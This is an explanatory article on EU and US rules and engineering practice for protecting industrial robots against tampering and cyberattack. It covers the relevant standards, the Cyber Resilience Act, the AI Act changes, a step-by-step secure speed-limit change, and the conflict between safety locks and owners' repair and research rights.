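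The protections include switching off unused network services, strong login checks for settings such as speed limits, and verified start-up. If the machine detects altered safety messages, it must enter a safe state. Outsiders must be able to read the logs, or the logs must come with enough documentation for someone to write a converter. If a digital log is not reasonably possible, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

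IBF Solutions lists checksums alongside digital signatures as ways to detect manipulated messages, but a manufacturer should not conclude from this that a plain checksum is acceptable.

The standard's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. The draft's published scope covers section 1.1.9 and two points of section 1.2.1, one on outside influences and one on logs, but not the point that restricts changes to safety limits. A manufacturer could therefore follow EN 50742 completely and still have to work out alone how far an integrator may raise a speed.

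The timing is also tight. IBF Solutions expects the Commission to publish the first list of standards for the Regulation before the end of 2026, and expects most of them to be standards already listed under the old directive. The list matters especially to makers of separate safety controllers, who may assess their own products only if they follow listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If EN 50742 is not on the list by January 2027, some of them may need a notified body.

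### ISO 10218 and the levels of IEC 62443

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial-robot standard, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. They cover a flaw that lets an unauthorised person raise the force limit, for example, but not one that only exposes production figures. The standard leaves most of the technical detail to specialised security standards.

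ISO 10218 may also take longer to gain legal effect in Europe. The international bodies ISO and IEC have sued over free public access to harmonised standards, and IBF Solutions reports that the dispute is blocking the listing of standards that carry their names, such as ISO 14119 on guard interlocks. The European version of ISO 10218 would presumably be blocked too, but EN 50742 should not be, since it is CENELEC's own standard.

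IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under EN 50742, manufacturers can follow it as an alternative route, which suits those who already use it. Its security levels describe the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The last column of the table gives a rough comparison with the cases described earlier.

| Level | Attacker | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
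| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident | A worker who changes the wrong setting |
| 2 | Someone acting on purpose with simple means, few resources and general skills | Someone who looks up a default password |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | The forged configuration of 2017 |
| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources and strong motivation | Triton |

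At level 1, several people may share a login. From level 2 upwards, the system must identify each person, so a safety password that a whole shift knows is no longer enough.

The series also distinguishes the level an owner needs, the level a product can provide, and the level the installation reaches. A safety controller may be capable of level 3, but if the installer leaves its default password unchanged, it is open to a level 2 attacker. A certificate for the controller therefore does not prove that the robot cell is secure.

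### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also affects robots, because it covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings, protect them from unauthorised access and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Machinery Regulation has no comparable duty to supply updates. Unitree's slow response to the Bluetooth flaw shows why such a duty is useful.

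A robot manufacturer has to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Much of the evidence for one can also be used for the other, because protection against unauthorised access also protects against corruption. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed two general standards on the cybersecurity of such products as being in their final vote in October 2026.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty takes effect before the rest of the Act and covers products already on the market. It would not have applied to the Universal Robots flaw of May 2026 if, as CISA reported, nobody was known to be exploiting it.

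In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act so that most of its requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires them to apply by 2 August 2028.

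According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main benefit is that a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine, but the actual effect depends on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that manufacturers now have two years without equivalent rules for AI that protects workers. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The article is right that the Machinery Regulation has nothing equivalent on matters such as training data. But the Regulation has some rules on AI, including the one-year log of safety decisions for self-evolving systems, which might well have recorded the forklift's failure.

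The same amendment postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even without the move to the Machinery Regulation. The move does add a risk, because the European Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text, and the AI Act's requirements do not automatically return if the replacement is late.

| Date | What starts to apply to robots |
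|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI, within the Machinery Regulation |

### Practice in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal law does not require a manufacturer to show that an industrial robot is protected against tampering before selling it. The workplace-safety agency OSHA supervises employers and has no standard specifically for robots.

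The 2025 edition of the American robot standard, R15.06, adopted ISO 10218, so an American integrator can follow nearly the same text as a German one. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it, but a company that ignores it may have trouble defending itself in court after an injury. American manufacturers have to meet the European rules for robots they export to the EU, and some will probably build the same protections into all their robots.

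### One change of speed, step by step

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes next to people at up to 0.30 m/s. With the 15 kg effective mass used earlier, a blow to the chest would reach about 157 N, below the 280 N limit. The owner wants more output, and the integrator calculates that 0.50 m/s would raise the force to about 261 N. The following procedure is one way to make the change safely, though the Regulation does not prescribe these exact steps.

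The integrator's engineer logs in with her own account and a card, and operators' accounts cannot change limits. This prevents a worker from changing them with a shared password seen on a note, and it lets the robot identify which account made each request. An intruder who has taken over the engineer's laptop can still wait for her to log in and then change the limits.

**Physical switch.** She then turns a key on the safety controller to a position for changing settings, which a remote intruder cannot do. At the Saudi plant, this protection failed because staff had left keys in the wrong position. Here the controller keeps the motors without power until she turns the key back, so a forgotten key stops production and somebody will soon notice. (A walking robot would have to sit down first.)

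The arm's manufacturer limits the safety controller to speeds up to 1.0 m/s, so if the engineer types 5.0 instead of 0.50, the controller rejects the value. It would accept 0.90 m/s, at which a blow would reach about 470 N, because the manufacturer cannot know what the arm will carry or which part of the body it might hit.

The engineer signs the complete configuration, along with the robot's serial number and a version number, using a secret key on her card. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But an intruder in the main computer could show her a speed of 0.50 on the screen and send 0.90 to the card for signing. The card reader therefore needs its own small display, where she reads the speed before she approves it.

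The safety controller checks the configuration's signature itself, so an intruder in the main computer cannot interfere with the check. It also compares the serial and version numbers. Together, these checks catch a forged configuration, a genuine one for a different robot, and an old one from when the arm stood behind a fence. If any check fails, the controller keeps the previous limits in force.

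Before restarting the robot, with nobody near the arm, the engineer commands a speed slightly above 0.50 m/s and confirms that the safety controller stops the arm. She also tries the emergency stop and uses a sensor to measure how hard the arm hits. The Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions.

The test can catch an error that every earlier step missed. If the arm now carries 15 kg but the settings still say 5 kg, its effective mass is 25 kg instead of 15 kg. A blow at 0.50 m/s then exceeds the limit, at about 310 N, even though the right person signed off on a speed within the permitted range. After the test, the arm starts only when somebody deliberately presses start.

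The safety controller logs the old and new limits, the time, the engineer's identity and the test result. The log can reveal a change that nobody remembers approving, or a limit that someone regularly raises and then lowers before each inspection, but it cannot prevent a bad change. A copy should go to a separate computer in case an intruder destroys the original, as happened with the firewall logs in Poland.

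If every adjustment takes this much work, people will look for ways to avoid the procedure. Lowering a speed limit rarely endangers anyone, so an operator could be allowed to do it with just a login and a log entry. The procedure also cannot stop an engineer who has the card and the key from approving a speed she knows is too high. A second person's signature would help, but a small integrator may have only one engineer.

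### Repair, owners' control and security research

All of these locks can also be used against the owner. If only the manufacturer can sign a configuration, the owner has to pay the manufacturer each time they fit a new gripper, and may be left with an unusable robot if the manufacturer goes out of business. Owners also sometimes need deep access to make a robot safer, as Mayoral-Vilches said of Unitree's robots.

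Security researchers need similar access, as the discovery of the Go1's remote-access service showed. Locking firmware against all inspection makes it harder to loosen a limit, but also makes it harder for anyone outside the manufacturer to find a backdoor.

The Machinery Regulation answers part of this objection. It requires protection against corruption but does not specify who must hold the keys, and it treats some interventions as legitimate. A manufacturer could give the owner the configuration key and keep only the firmware key. Ordinary repairs do not count as substantial modifications, because they restore the machine without adding a risk. The Regulation governs the sale and modification of machines and does not forbid a researcher from studying a robot she owns.

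Other European laws give owners some rights as well:

- Under the software directive of 2009, a lawful user may study and test how a program works, and may decompile it (turn it back into a readable form) in limited circumstances, such as to make another program work with it.
- The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users obtain the data that their connected machines generate and pass it to an independent repairer.
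- The right-to-repair directive, which applies from 31 July 2026, restricts software and hardware obstacles to repair, but only for listed consumer products such as washing machines and phones. Industrial robots are not on the list.
- The Cyber Resilience Act will oblige manufacturers to have a policy for receiving and handling reports of security flaws.

In the United States, copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks on software. The Copyright Office reviews exceptions every three years, and the current ones allow good-faith security research and the repair of consumer devices and vehicles, among other things. In 2024 repair advocates asked for an exception for commercial and industrial equipment but got one only for commercial food-preparation equipment in shops and restaurants. The exceptions do not allow people to distribute tools for breaking the locks, so a workshop without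 its own expert gains little from them.

None of these laws gives the owner of an industrial robot a general right to the signing keys. A small workshop that buys a used arm from a bankrupt company could end up with a working machine whose limits nobody has a lawful and practical way to change. Researchers also still risk prosecution when a flaw is in the manufacturer's cloud service, as it partly was with the G1, because testing someone else's server without permission can be a crime.

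The case for a lock is strongest for the few settings, such as speed, force and protected zones, where a change could injure someone other than the owner. It is weak for fault codes, spare parts and the list of programs running on the robot, since access to these does not loosen any limit. Manufacturers could lock the safety controller and leave most of the main computer open to the owner. This only works if the safety controller keeps the robot safe whatever the main computer commands, but a robot exposed to intruders needs that protection anyway.

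For the locked settings, the manufacturer could leave a spare signing key with an independent body, which would release it if the company closed or stopped supporting the robot. The body would attract thieves, and whoever received the key would still have to assess the risks of a new limit. But the owner of the used arm could at least have a qualified integrator change its speed, instead of scrapping it or paying someone to break the lock.
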